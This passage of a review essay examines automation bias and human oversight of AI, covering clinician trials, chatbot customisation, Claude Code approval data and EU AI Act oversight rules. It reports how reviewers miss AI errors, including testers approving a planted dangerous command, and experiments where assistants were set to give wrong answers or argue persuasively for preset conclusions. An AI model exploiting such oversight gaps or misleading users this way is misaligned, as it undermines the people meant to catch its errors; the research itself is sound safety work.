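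Correct suggestions probably helped the readers, so these drops in accuracy overstate the harm from wrong suggestions compared with having no suggestion. Even so, very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays, each with advice labeled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Human experts wrote all the advice, and two of the eight pieces each participant saw were wrong. The radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as AI, but the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. A hospital that surveyed their attitudes would have expected them to rely on AI advice less than they did.

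Gaube and colleagues describe 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians as susceptible because they misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians diagnosed both correctly. Radiologists therefore misdiagnosed about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 62%. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of misdiagnosing each case, about 25% would misdiagnose both, close to the 28% observed. Two cases are too few to identify individual clinicians who are especially easy to mislead, so a hospital could not use such a short test to decide whom to trust with an aid.

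Explanations did little to prevent overreliance in a similar experiment, as in many experiments outside medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 clinicians judged written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without an AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used. The difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

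Language models produce the same problem, even among physicians who have learned about their weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half then saw accurate recommendations on six cases, and the other half saw recommendations with errors planted in three of the six. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, scores on those were more than 20 points lower.

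General training in AI did not prevent the harm in this trial, and without an untrained group for comparison, we cannot tell whether the course reduced it. Physicians who had worked on a particular model might do better because they could know which cases it tends to get wrong, whereas the course could teach only the kinds of error that language models make.

Nurses were also misled when they got feedback after every case. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 fictional patients each, with recommendations from a language model. The clinicians accepted 84% of the right recommendations. They also accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though they reported trusting those less, so their discrimination was 34 percentage points.

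These clinicians did improve on the aid. The researchers had designed it to be right 48% of the time, and the clinicians responded correctly 66% of the time, though they still let through half of its errors. The participants came from a paid online panel and the researchers did not verify their credentials, so performance on a ward could be better or worse.

Clinicians can also fail to benefit from a good model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. If helping to build the aid had made those physicians defer to it more, someone worried about underuse would have seen a clear improvement, but the same change would have harmed the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment.

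Very few studies test an aid that clinicians helped to develop. One is *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026). Senior kidney specialists and obstetricians worked with the developers over six years. The clinicians rejected a bare risk score, so the developers chose a model that could show how each patient's risk had changed over time. In a test with 16 clinicians, the aid lowered their mental workload and raised their confidence in their diagnoses, but accuracy stayed about the same.

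Davis and Kottemann found that planners who used what-if analysis were more confident but no more accurate, which is a reason for caution about the aid. But senior clinicians also explored the data behind the predictions more actively than junior ones, which could help them notice errors. Zhu and colleagues compared working with the aid to working without it, but did not compare clinicians who had helped shape it with those who had not, so nobody can tell whether involvement contributed to either result.

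Seeing a model's working may also raise trust without removing overreliance. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians compare language models on 315 cases. In 84% of cases, the physicians preferred the reasoning of a model that visibly used tools such as calculators and literature searches, but they sometimes ranked its answer first when it was wrong.

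### Whether the benefit spreads and lasts

Only a few nurses can join a design team, so a hospital needs any benefit from their involvement to reach their colleagues. At Duke, the team seems to have passed on confidence in the model more than knowledge of its errors. Training showed colleagues the model's overall performance and individual cases in which it could have detected sepsis hours before the diagnosis. Nurses practised on a test version filled with made-up data, which would teach them how to use the screen but not which real patients the model tends to misjudge.

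The interviews suggest that knowledge of the model did not spread far. Nurses and physicians felt they did not understand it well enough to assess its validity. Physicians sometimes asked why it had rated a patient as high risk, and nurses could not explain. Yet nurses outside the design team also thought well of the model. Their colleagues' enthusiasm may have contributed, but nurses also said their trust grew as they saw the model identify patients correctly.

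A design team could share its knowledge more usefully by collecting real cases that the model got wrong, both false alarms and missed patients, and having colleagues work through them. In the Berlin experiments, practice with failures helped much more than a warning did.

The need is greater when a model moves to another hospital. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke's model on 205,005 past emergency department visits at another health system, Summa Health. Depending on the site, the model would rate a patient with sepsis as riskier than a patient without it 91% to 96% of the time. But because sepsis is rare, only about 18% to 25% of its alerts would have been right, averaged over the possible alert thresholds.

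The model's accuracy seems to carry over to new hospitals, though several of its developers co-wrote the study. Because the study used past records, it did not test how staff would respond to the alerts. Nurses at a new hospital would have to deal with all the false alarms without a colleague from the design team to ask about them.

Updates could also make a design team's knowledge out of date. Suppose a nurse knows that a model underestimates sepsis risk in patients who take fever-suppressing drugs. Retraining fixes that fault but makes the model overestimate risk in patients recovering from surgery. She may keep double-checking the first group and accept false alarms about the second. Retraining a sepsis model is also difficult because its alerts change the data. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record.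 None of the clinical studies above retested users after an update.

Clinicians' own skills may also fade. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which physicians' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods, so other changes could explain the drop. If AI use did cause it, nurses who helped design a model could remember its weak points and still become worse at recognising the patients it tends to get wrong.

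### The objection that reliance misses clinical value

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers pay too much attention to whether clinicians accept or reject an aid's advice. Clinicians often use part of a recommendation, or treat it as a reason to look more closely. An aid's prediction may also be only a small part of their work, and they may find uses for it that its developers never expected, such as explaining a decision to a patient.

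On this view, a wrong alert that a nurse accepts is not always harmful, because it may lead to an extra test that reveals a different problem. Physicians using Sepsis Watch gave some support for this when they reported watching patients more closely or ordering tests sooner even if they did not trust an alert. An experiment that recorded only whether they rejected the alert would have missed this. Sivaraman and colleagues also want clinicians to be core collaborators throughout development, partly because this helps developers find more useful roles for an aid. That is a good reason to involve clinicians even if involvement never improves anyone's ability to catch errors.

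The objection is strongest for false alarms that lead to a cheap, harmless check. It is weaker when a model wrongly rates a patient as low risk and a nurse therefore does nothing, because no extra test will reveal the mistake. Even false alarms take attention away from other patients and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Sivaraman and colleagues want to make measures of reliance more realistic, not abandon them. A hospital that depends on nurses to catch a model's errors still needs to know how many they catch, but it should record what nurses do next as well as whether they agree with the model.

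### A trial that would settle the question

A hospital group about to introduce a new aid at many emergency departments could extend the experiment proposed earlier to test whether any benefit of helping to build the aid also spreads to colleagues and lasts after the aid is updated. The group would ask nurses at every hospital to volunteer, then randomly choose which hospitals send nurses to the design team and which of their volunteers go. At the other hospitals, it would randomly choose some volunteers to spend the same number of hours on cases the model got wrong. Every hospital would then receive the same aid.

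| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Nurses on the design team and untrained volunteers at hospitals that sent nobody | Does taking part change how nurses respond to wrong advice? |
| Nurses on the design team and volunteers who only practised on the model's failures | Does design work add anything to practice with failures? |
| Volunteers left out at hospitals that sent nurses and untrained volunteers at hospitals that sent nobody | Does any benefit, or any excess trust, pass to colleagues? |

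Six months after the launch, nurses from each group would work through recorded cases in which the model's advice was sometimes wrong. For each case, the nurse would decide whether to call a physician, order a test, examine the patient again or do nothing. Physicians who had not seen the advice would judge which actions were appropriate. After the next major update, different nurses from the same groups would take a new test that included errors introduced by the update.

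The comparison between colleagues would need the most hospitals, because nurses who work together tend to think alike. The earlier estimate of about 110 nurses in each group assumed that nurses' scores did not depend on their hospital. If each hospital supplied ten nurses, and scores within a hospital were slightly correlated (0.05), the trial would need about 160 nurses from 16 hospitals in each group.

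A smaller hospital group could still compare nurses on the design team with other volunteers, though it would learn less about whether the benefit spreads. In a trial of any size, outside researchers should choose the test cases and analyse the answers, because nurses who spent months on the design team have a stake in the results, as the developers do. Mark Sendak, who works on Sepsis Watch, told Scientific American that he hoped for more trials guided by partners with no such stake.

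## Whether customising and daily use make people check language models less

Any nurse who uses an already released chatbot built on a large language model can customise it in minutes, without joining a design team. Millions of people can therefore have some influence over their own assistant, and this may lead them to check its answers more carefully or less.

### What users can change after release

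ChatGPT lets users write custom instructions, which the software adds to the model's input in every conversation. A memory feature stores facts about users, such as their job or preferences, for use in later answers. Users can also set up assistants for particular tasks, which OpenAI calls GPTs and Google calls Gems. Users of a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands) can decide which commands it may run without asking.

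This kind of customisation does not retrain the model. It changes the text the model responds to, but leaves unchanged the numerical weights, set in training, that determine how it responds. Suppose a model has learned the wrong maximum dose of a drug, and a nurse tells it to answer briefly in her hospital's units. It will still give the wrong dose, though the new format may make the answer look more reliable. If she notices the error and the assistant stores her correction, it will probably get that dose right next time, but its errors about other drugs will remain.

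Customisation can improve accuracy if it gives the model information it lacked, which telling it to be accurate does not do. For example, the nurse could upload her hospital's dosing guide and tell the assistant to answer only from that.

In *I wanted it to feel more personal* (July 2026), Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues asked 169 people why they had customised an AI assistant or companion. Most wanted more useful help, but 24% mentioned trust and reliability. Some of this group hoped to do less checking, and one had told the AI to "double check and triple check" its answers against credible sources. Another 19% wanted the AI to challenge them, often because the standard version agreed with them too readily, but one complained that the model kept flattering them despite instructions to stop.

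Several participants said they were more confident in the answers because they had set the assistant's tone, values, sources or boundaries. Choosing good sources justifies more confidence, but choosing a tone does not. Others recognised that customising had not changed the underlying system, including one who wrote that "beneath whatever shell I created, it's the same entity/system". The study relied on participants' own accounts and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether those who asked for pushback accepted fewer wrong answers.

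Skjuve and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Song and others, in which people who customised an AI felt more psychological ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed. This suggests that they may be less likely to check the AI's next answer after noticing an error. It does not mean that they missed more errors, because people can only forgive failures they notice.

### Meaning to check and checking

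In *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, Lee, Hua and Alayoubi studied checking directly in an experiment at Penn State. They had 194 people give Google's Gemini four set prompts, each containing a controversial health question that might make them suspect misinformation. One group did not customise the responses, another was free to, and the third was told to.

Customising Gemini gave people a greater sense of control, which made them more satisfied, made Gemini seem more credible, and strengthened their intention to check its facts. Finding Gemini more credible did not affect people's intention to check, although the researchers had predicted that it would weaken it.

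The result on credibility supports the inflation view, since restyling an answer does not make it more likely to be true. The result on intentions is evidence against that view, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone looked up a claim. A person who has just read a doubtful health claim can easily intend to check it and then be too busy.

The researchers could not randomly assign a sense of control, as they did customisation, and people who generally feel in control may also be people who like to verify things. The conclusion that customising the style of responses may lead to "socially responsible usage" is therefore premature. A repeat of the experiment could give participants a search window and record whether they opened it.

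### Advice that the assistant tailors

An assistant that has stored facts about its user can also use them to make its arguments more persuasive. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three drug-company shares that were about equally good investments. Participants then discussed the shares with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had set in advance, and ranked them again. When the AI framed its arguments around a participant's circumstances and values, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Matching the AI's style to participants' personalities had no reliable effect on their decisions. People who got the tailored arguments noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI detectably higher for trustworthiness or for how often it was correct.

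In another experiment, tailoring made no detectable difference to decisions. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city's flood barriers. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Some participants got explanations with analogies from their own job or hobby, and some got a warm tone with praise and emojis. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

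The two experiments' results may differ because the tailoring changed different things. Rahman and colleagues had the AI emphasise whatever mattered to each participant, whereas the analogies in the flood experiment added nothing about the budget. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiments could measure how far people followed the AI but not whether they overrelied on it.

In the flood experiment, people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI had less trust in the assistant's competence, yet were more likely to follow it. These self-ratings covered seven AI-related items and may partly reflect confidence. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overestimated their ability to judge the assistant's arguments, or followed it without thinking highly of it. The students in Skitka's flight simulation likewise underrated an aid that they followed too often. General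 knowledge of AI does not seem to offer much protection against overreliance, a pattern also seen among the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

### How readily people accept wrong answers

How careful people are with an assistant they have not customised is a baseline for judging whether customising makes them less careful. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School paper reporting three experiments with 1,372 people. The questions all had a tempting wrong answer. A well-known question of this type is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five.

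Participants could consult a chatbot on each question, and did so about half the time. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others. The table covers only the questions on which participants consulted the chatbot.

| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
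| 1: no time limit, pay or feedback | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| 2: 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| 3: no pay for accuracy or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| 3: pay for accuracy and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, access to a chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

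The 80% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because participants did not first answer on their own. People working alone got only 45.8% of the questions right, so many of those who followed the tempting answer would have chosen it anyway. Accuracy was 14 points lower, at 31.5%, on questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong. If the drop came entirely from the 53% of those questions on which people consulted it, its advice lowered their accuracy there by about 27 points. By this estimate, only about a third of the people who followed a wrong answer would otherwise have been right.

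Pay and feedback together more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, and people also followed slightly more right answers. They therefore became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which few of the experiments on involvement achieved. A likely reason is that these participants could check an answer by working it out, and now had a motive to do so. The experiment always combined pay with feedback, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

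In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could hardly work out the answers, but could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose questions that their model nearly always got wrong.

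In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Across the conditions in which people weren't paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. In a separate experiment, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined.

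The advice had this effect even when it appeared automatically, without people asking for it. They said they did not know in only 1% of responses, compared with 35% without the advice. Paying them 10 cents for a right answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one raised that share from 1% to 7%, and accuracy from 7% to 14%.

These figures show that an assistant's answer can stop people from admitting they don't know something. A two-step experiment can miss this effect if it forces everyone to give a first answer. A nurse who admits she doesn't know a dose will ask a pharmacist, but she may not think to ask if a chatbot gives her a confident answer. The figures don't estimate the harm from ordinary chatbots, though. Newer models often answered most of the film questions correctly, and an assistant that is almost always wrong gives people no chance to show that they can tell good advice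 from bad.

### Whether repeated use makes people more careful

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* also tested repeated use without the feedback that had taught people to rely less on a bad model. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model. With feedback, a model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the model that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%, but this difference was not reliable.

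Whether and how soon users find out that a language model was wrong depends on the task. A programmer may find out within seconds that a suggested line of code does not run, but someone who asks about a supplement may never learn that the answer was wrong. Daily use is therefore more likely to calibrate people's trust in a model's code than in its health advice.

The evidence on frequent users is mixed. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports on people who planned events with help from an AI whose answers left out information. They rarely checked the answers, and those who used such tools more often outside the study relied on the advice more. In the flood experiment, frequent users also trusted the assistant more, but they were not significantly more likely to follow it. Both findings are correlations, and people who already trust AI may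 use it more. Neither study followed the same people as they gained experience.

### Approvals and interruptions of coding agents

Coding agents offer better evidence on experience, because the software records what users do. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users by default to approve each action. According to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

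This may not be complacency, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A developer who doesn't approve individual commands but reads the plan, watches the work and tests the result may supervise more than one who approves every command without reading it.

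Later data suggest that many approvals involve little checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run an action, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Anthropic also had a research company replace one request with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

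In decision-aid terms, the testers accepted 86% of the wrong advice. Ordinary users approved 97% of all requests, only about 11 points more, which suggests that people distinguish little between good and bad advice, though the two groups were different people in different settings. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result.

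If approvals catch so little, users lose little protection by giving them up, but experienced users may still not supervise well in other ways. Users most often interrupted to give the agent technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came when users already had the help they needed. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may also do more in each turn. If its turns contain twice as many actions, users who interrupt at the same rate per action will interrupt nearly twice as many turns. People who reach 750 sessions are also probably those for whom the agent worked well from the start.

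Some customisation removes checks by design. By June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A rule limited to harmless commands could leave a developer more attention for risky ones, but a developer who relies on a broad rule is asked to approve almost nothing and needs another way to catch mistakes.

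Knowledge of the task may matter more than experience of the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each message from an expert in the subject led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Even so, after something had gone wrong, 15% of experts' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'.

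So people can delegate more and still get better results. However, a language model rated users' expertise from the same transcripts it used to judge success, and the rating took into account whether users corrected the agent. Some of the link between expertise and success may therefore come from the method. None of these datasets shows what share of an agent's harmful actions experienced users stop in their own projects, which is needed to judge whether their supervision works.

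### Separating ownership from improvement

None of these studies gave people the same wrong answers from both an assistant they had configured and a ready-made one. An experiment that did could show whether configuring an assistant makes people less likely to catch its errors.

Feeling ownership of an assistant could make people check it less or more. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, surveyed a small group of mostly heavy AI users, 52 of whom completed every question. People felt little ownership of work when they had only approved the AI's output, and more when they had led the work or rewritten it. Some said that rejecting bad output had made the work feel more like their own, while one who did not understand AI-written code felt no responsibility for it. These people were describing ownership of the work rather than of the assistant, but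 someone who feels responsible for an assistant might also check it more.

In the experiment, nurses would write instructions for an assistant that answers questions about drug doses. The researchers would pair nurses who had written similar instructions. One nurse in each pair would use her own assistant for two weeks, and the other would use a copy of it that she believed was ready-made. A third group would use the standard version.

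Everyone would then take a test with the same prepared answers, some right and some wrong. The software would reword these to suit each assistant's instructions without changing their content. The two nurses in a pair would therefore read identical words, and both would have spent two weeks with equally accurate assistants. If the nurses who wrote the instructions accepted more wrong answers than their partners, a better assistant or a more pleasant style could not explain it. Comparing the nurses who used copies with the third group would show the effect of the instructions.

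The researchers should also run every configured assistant on several hundred questions with known answers. If a nurse's instructions had cut an assistant's error rate from 20% to 10%, both nurses in the pair would have good reason to trust it more than the standard version. The test would show whether they had also become worse at spotting the remaining errors.

During the test, the nurses would have a dosing guide on the screen, and the software would record when they opened it, to show whether those who say they intend to check actually do. The nurses should also be able to answer "I don't know". The assistant's wrong answers should be ones that about half of nurses accept in a trial run. If 80% accepted them from a ready-made assistant, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments, there would be little room for ownership to raise the figure.

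Researchers could also randomly assign some nurses to write instructions about tone, and others to write instructions that make the assistant cite sources and point out its doubts. They would let these instructions fully affect the answers, because a warning on a wrong answer is a real improvement. If the second kind of instruction led nurses to open the guide more often when the answer was wrong, but not when it was right, customisation would have helped them check.

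This experiment would be easier to run than one with design teams, because each nurse can configure her own assistant in an afternoon. By the same calculation as before, it could detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong answers accepted with about 110 nurses in each group.

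## What this means for human oversight as a safety mechanism

The evidence so far makes it doubtful that a person overseeing an AI system will notice wrong outputs and stop them, although organisations that rely on such oversight usually assume so. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment accepted half of a language model's wrong recommendations, and Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of dangerous commands.

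Keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on AI in government, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026). *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a brief from the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls human oversight a standard way to promote accountability but notes a shortage of research on what it should look like in practice.

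### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and attention, and the intention to reduce risk. For example, a nurse who checks a sepsis model needs the ability to recognise a wrong score, time to look for one, authority to act on it, and enough independence from the model's makers to be willing to find fault with the model.

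Involvement is most likely to improve an overseer's ability to recognise errors, mainly of the kinds she saw during development. It does not stop a score from shaping how people read the rest of the evidence, which is another obstacle that Sterz and colleagues describe. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit it.

Users who help design a decision aid still have the same number of hours in a shift. Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School (2025). Nurses on a design team can help limit the workload. Duke's team, for example, agreed on a maximum of four high-risk alerts an hour. But managers might take the team's confidence in the model as a reason to allow less time for checking it.

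Users can easily overestimate their authority over a system. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a crash than those who had one. These are feelings, though, and Hunton's newspaper employees felt more in control after merely voicing an opinion. A nurse who spoke at every design meeting may likewise feel she has authority over the model even if nobody would act on her objection. Sterz and colleagues call such cases "pseudo-options". They also warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. However, a nurse who knows the developers at least knows whom to call when a model starts to fail.

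Involving users in development most clearly threatens their independence as reviewers. Sterz and colleagues treat conflicting interests as a threat to a reviewer's intentions, and give the example of a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. Users of decision aids often have two such roles already, and helping to design the aid can add a third. For example, a nurse who has promoted a model to her colleagues as home-grown has to admit her own mistake when she reports that it is unreliable.

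The same work could also improve her motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops where participants helped design oversight tools, suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing a system badly.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

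A common response to an unreliable reviewer is to add a second one. Suppose, using illustrative rates, that a system makes 10,000 decisions and 5% are wrong, so 500 errors reach a nurse. She accepts 40% of those errors, and a physician then reviews everything she accepted, including the 200 errors.

| Physician who reviews after the nurse | Share of the nurse's 200 missed errors accepted | Errors that pass both |
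|---|---|---|
| Independent of her, with the same skill | 40% | 80 |
| Shared the design work with her | 80% | 160 |

The independent physician removes 60% of the remaining errors, while the one from the design team removes only 20%. People on the same team may have read the same list of faults and heard the same explanations from the developers. If the team agreed that low scores after surgery were nothing to worry about, neither the nurse nor the physician from that team will question such a score.

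Testing the nurse and the physician separately would not reveal the problem. The physician from the design team could accept 160 of the 200 errors the nurse missed and 40 of the 300 she caught. That is 200 out of 500, or 40%, the same rate as the nurse's. Each would look as good as an independent reviewer. Only a comparison of which errors they missed would show that the second check was adding little.

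Even the figure of 80 is too low, because some errors are harder to see than others. If reviewers accept 20% of the easy half and 60% of the hard half, each still accepts 40% overall, but two reviewers with no connection to each other would let 100 errors through. Shared involvement would then add to the existing overlap in the errors they miss.

Reviewers can also reject correct outputs. If the nurse rejects 5% of the 9,500 correct outputs, she stops 475 of them while stopping 300 errors. Removing her would reduce the total number of mistakes, so her review is worthwhile only if accepting an error does more than about 1.6 times as much damage as rejecting a correct output. If the independent physician also rejects 5% of correct outputs, adding that physician is worthwhile only if this ratio is above about 3.8. For the physician from the design team, the ratio would have to be above about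 11, although someone who shared the nurse's trust in the model might also reject fewer correct outputs.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that when an AI is more accurate than a person, the two together often do worse than the AI alone, partly because people want to feel useful and underestimate the system. It recommends keeping people in the loop, but involving users in design and having systems flag the cases they handle badly. This is sensible advice for reducing needless overrides, but it leaves open whether the same users would still notice the errors that remain.

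### When outsiders know too little

One objection to independent reviewers is that they may know too little to catch errors. Someone who has never worked with a sepsis model won't know that it misreads patients on fever-suppressing drugs. Sterz and colleagues also list expertise in the task as something that helps oversight, since experienced physicians are better able to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

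In the example, though, an outsider can be much less skilled and still be more useful. The design-team physician accepts 80% of the errors the nurse missed, which leaves 160 errors. An outsider who accepts 70% of them would leave 140, despite missing far more errors than either the physician or the nurse on an ordinary test. If the outsider knows so little that they accept 90%, 180 errors remain and the objection is right. The outsider's usefulness depends on how well they catch errors that other people have already missed, which are probably harder than average.

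A reviewer from outside the project can still belong to the same profession. An experienced nurse from another ward knows what sepsis looks like and has no stake in the model. The hospital could have her judge some cases before giving her the design team's list of known faults, so that the list does not limit what she looks for. Some knowledge comes from people who are not professionals. CDT wants people affected by AI systems, such as those who receive public benefits, to have meaningful input into decisions about them. For example, a claimant may be the only person who knows that the income in the file is two years out of date.

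### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act uses to mean a tendency to rely or over-rely on an output automatically. This is looser than the usual meaning in psychology.

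These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed the dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

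Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think Article 14 gives the duty to address automation bias to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but an employer controls workload, training and the working environment, which also affect automation bias. Article 26 requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. They argue that Article 26 should cover the causes that employers control.

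They also fear that providers will assume a written warning is enough to make overseers aware of automation bias. A hospital could receive a manual with a paragraph on the subject, and nobody would know whether it had changed how any nurse worked. A breach would also be hard to prove, since accepting one error does not show that someone was biased. Experts might have to look for signs such as approvals that came too quickly for the reviewer to have read the case. And a provider anxious to comply could make overseers so wary that they reject good outputs.

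There is some evidence that telling people an AI system can make errors helps them oversee it. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who read that the system could make errors checked its information more than those who read only general information. Reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not have this effect. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this was a correlation. In Berlin, most students were unprepared for a real failure despite a warning, so more checking after a notice may not be enough to catch one.

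Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police, border and asylum authorities may be exempt. Separate checks prevent one reviewer from copying the other. But the article does not require either reviewer to be independent of the system's makers, so both could have learned how to interpret matches from the same design team.

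### The case against relying on oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let vendors and agencies avoid blame for the harm because the person who approved the decision is the easiest to hold responsible.

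User involvement could strengthen this effect. An agency can reassure critics by saying that its caseworkers helped design an algorithm and review every output, but neither fact shows how many errors they stop. Caseworkers may also find it harder to complain about a system they are credited with helping to design.

Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Walter (2023), writing about a draft of the AI Act, similarly wanted to use human monitors only where there was proof that they prevent harm in that specific case.

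A strict reading of this test might leave systems with no human check while researchers gathered the evidence. Green's version avoids this because an agency could not adopt an algorithm without evidence for its safeguard. That rule is reasonable for a new benefits algorithm, but it is harder to apply to a sepsis model that may save lives even if nurses catch few of its errors. A hospital might do better to justify that model by its accuracy without the nurses' help and treat any errors they catch as an added benefit.

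### Who pays for a missed error

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, could give either users or manufacturers a reason to prevent errors. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) uses a mathematical model to compare ways of dividing liability between them. In the model, a manufacturer sets an AI's accuracy and price. A user decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into judging what is at stake in each decision. A wrong decision may injure a third party who has no influence over either of them.

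If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule in the model makes them pay for all the harm. They then have every reason to take care, and they will pay less for an AI that exposes them to claims. Manufacturers therefore lose money on a poor product even though nobody can sue them.

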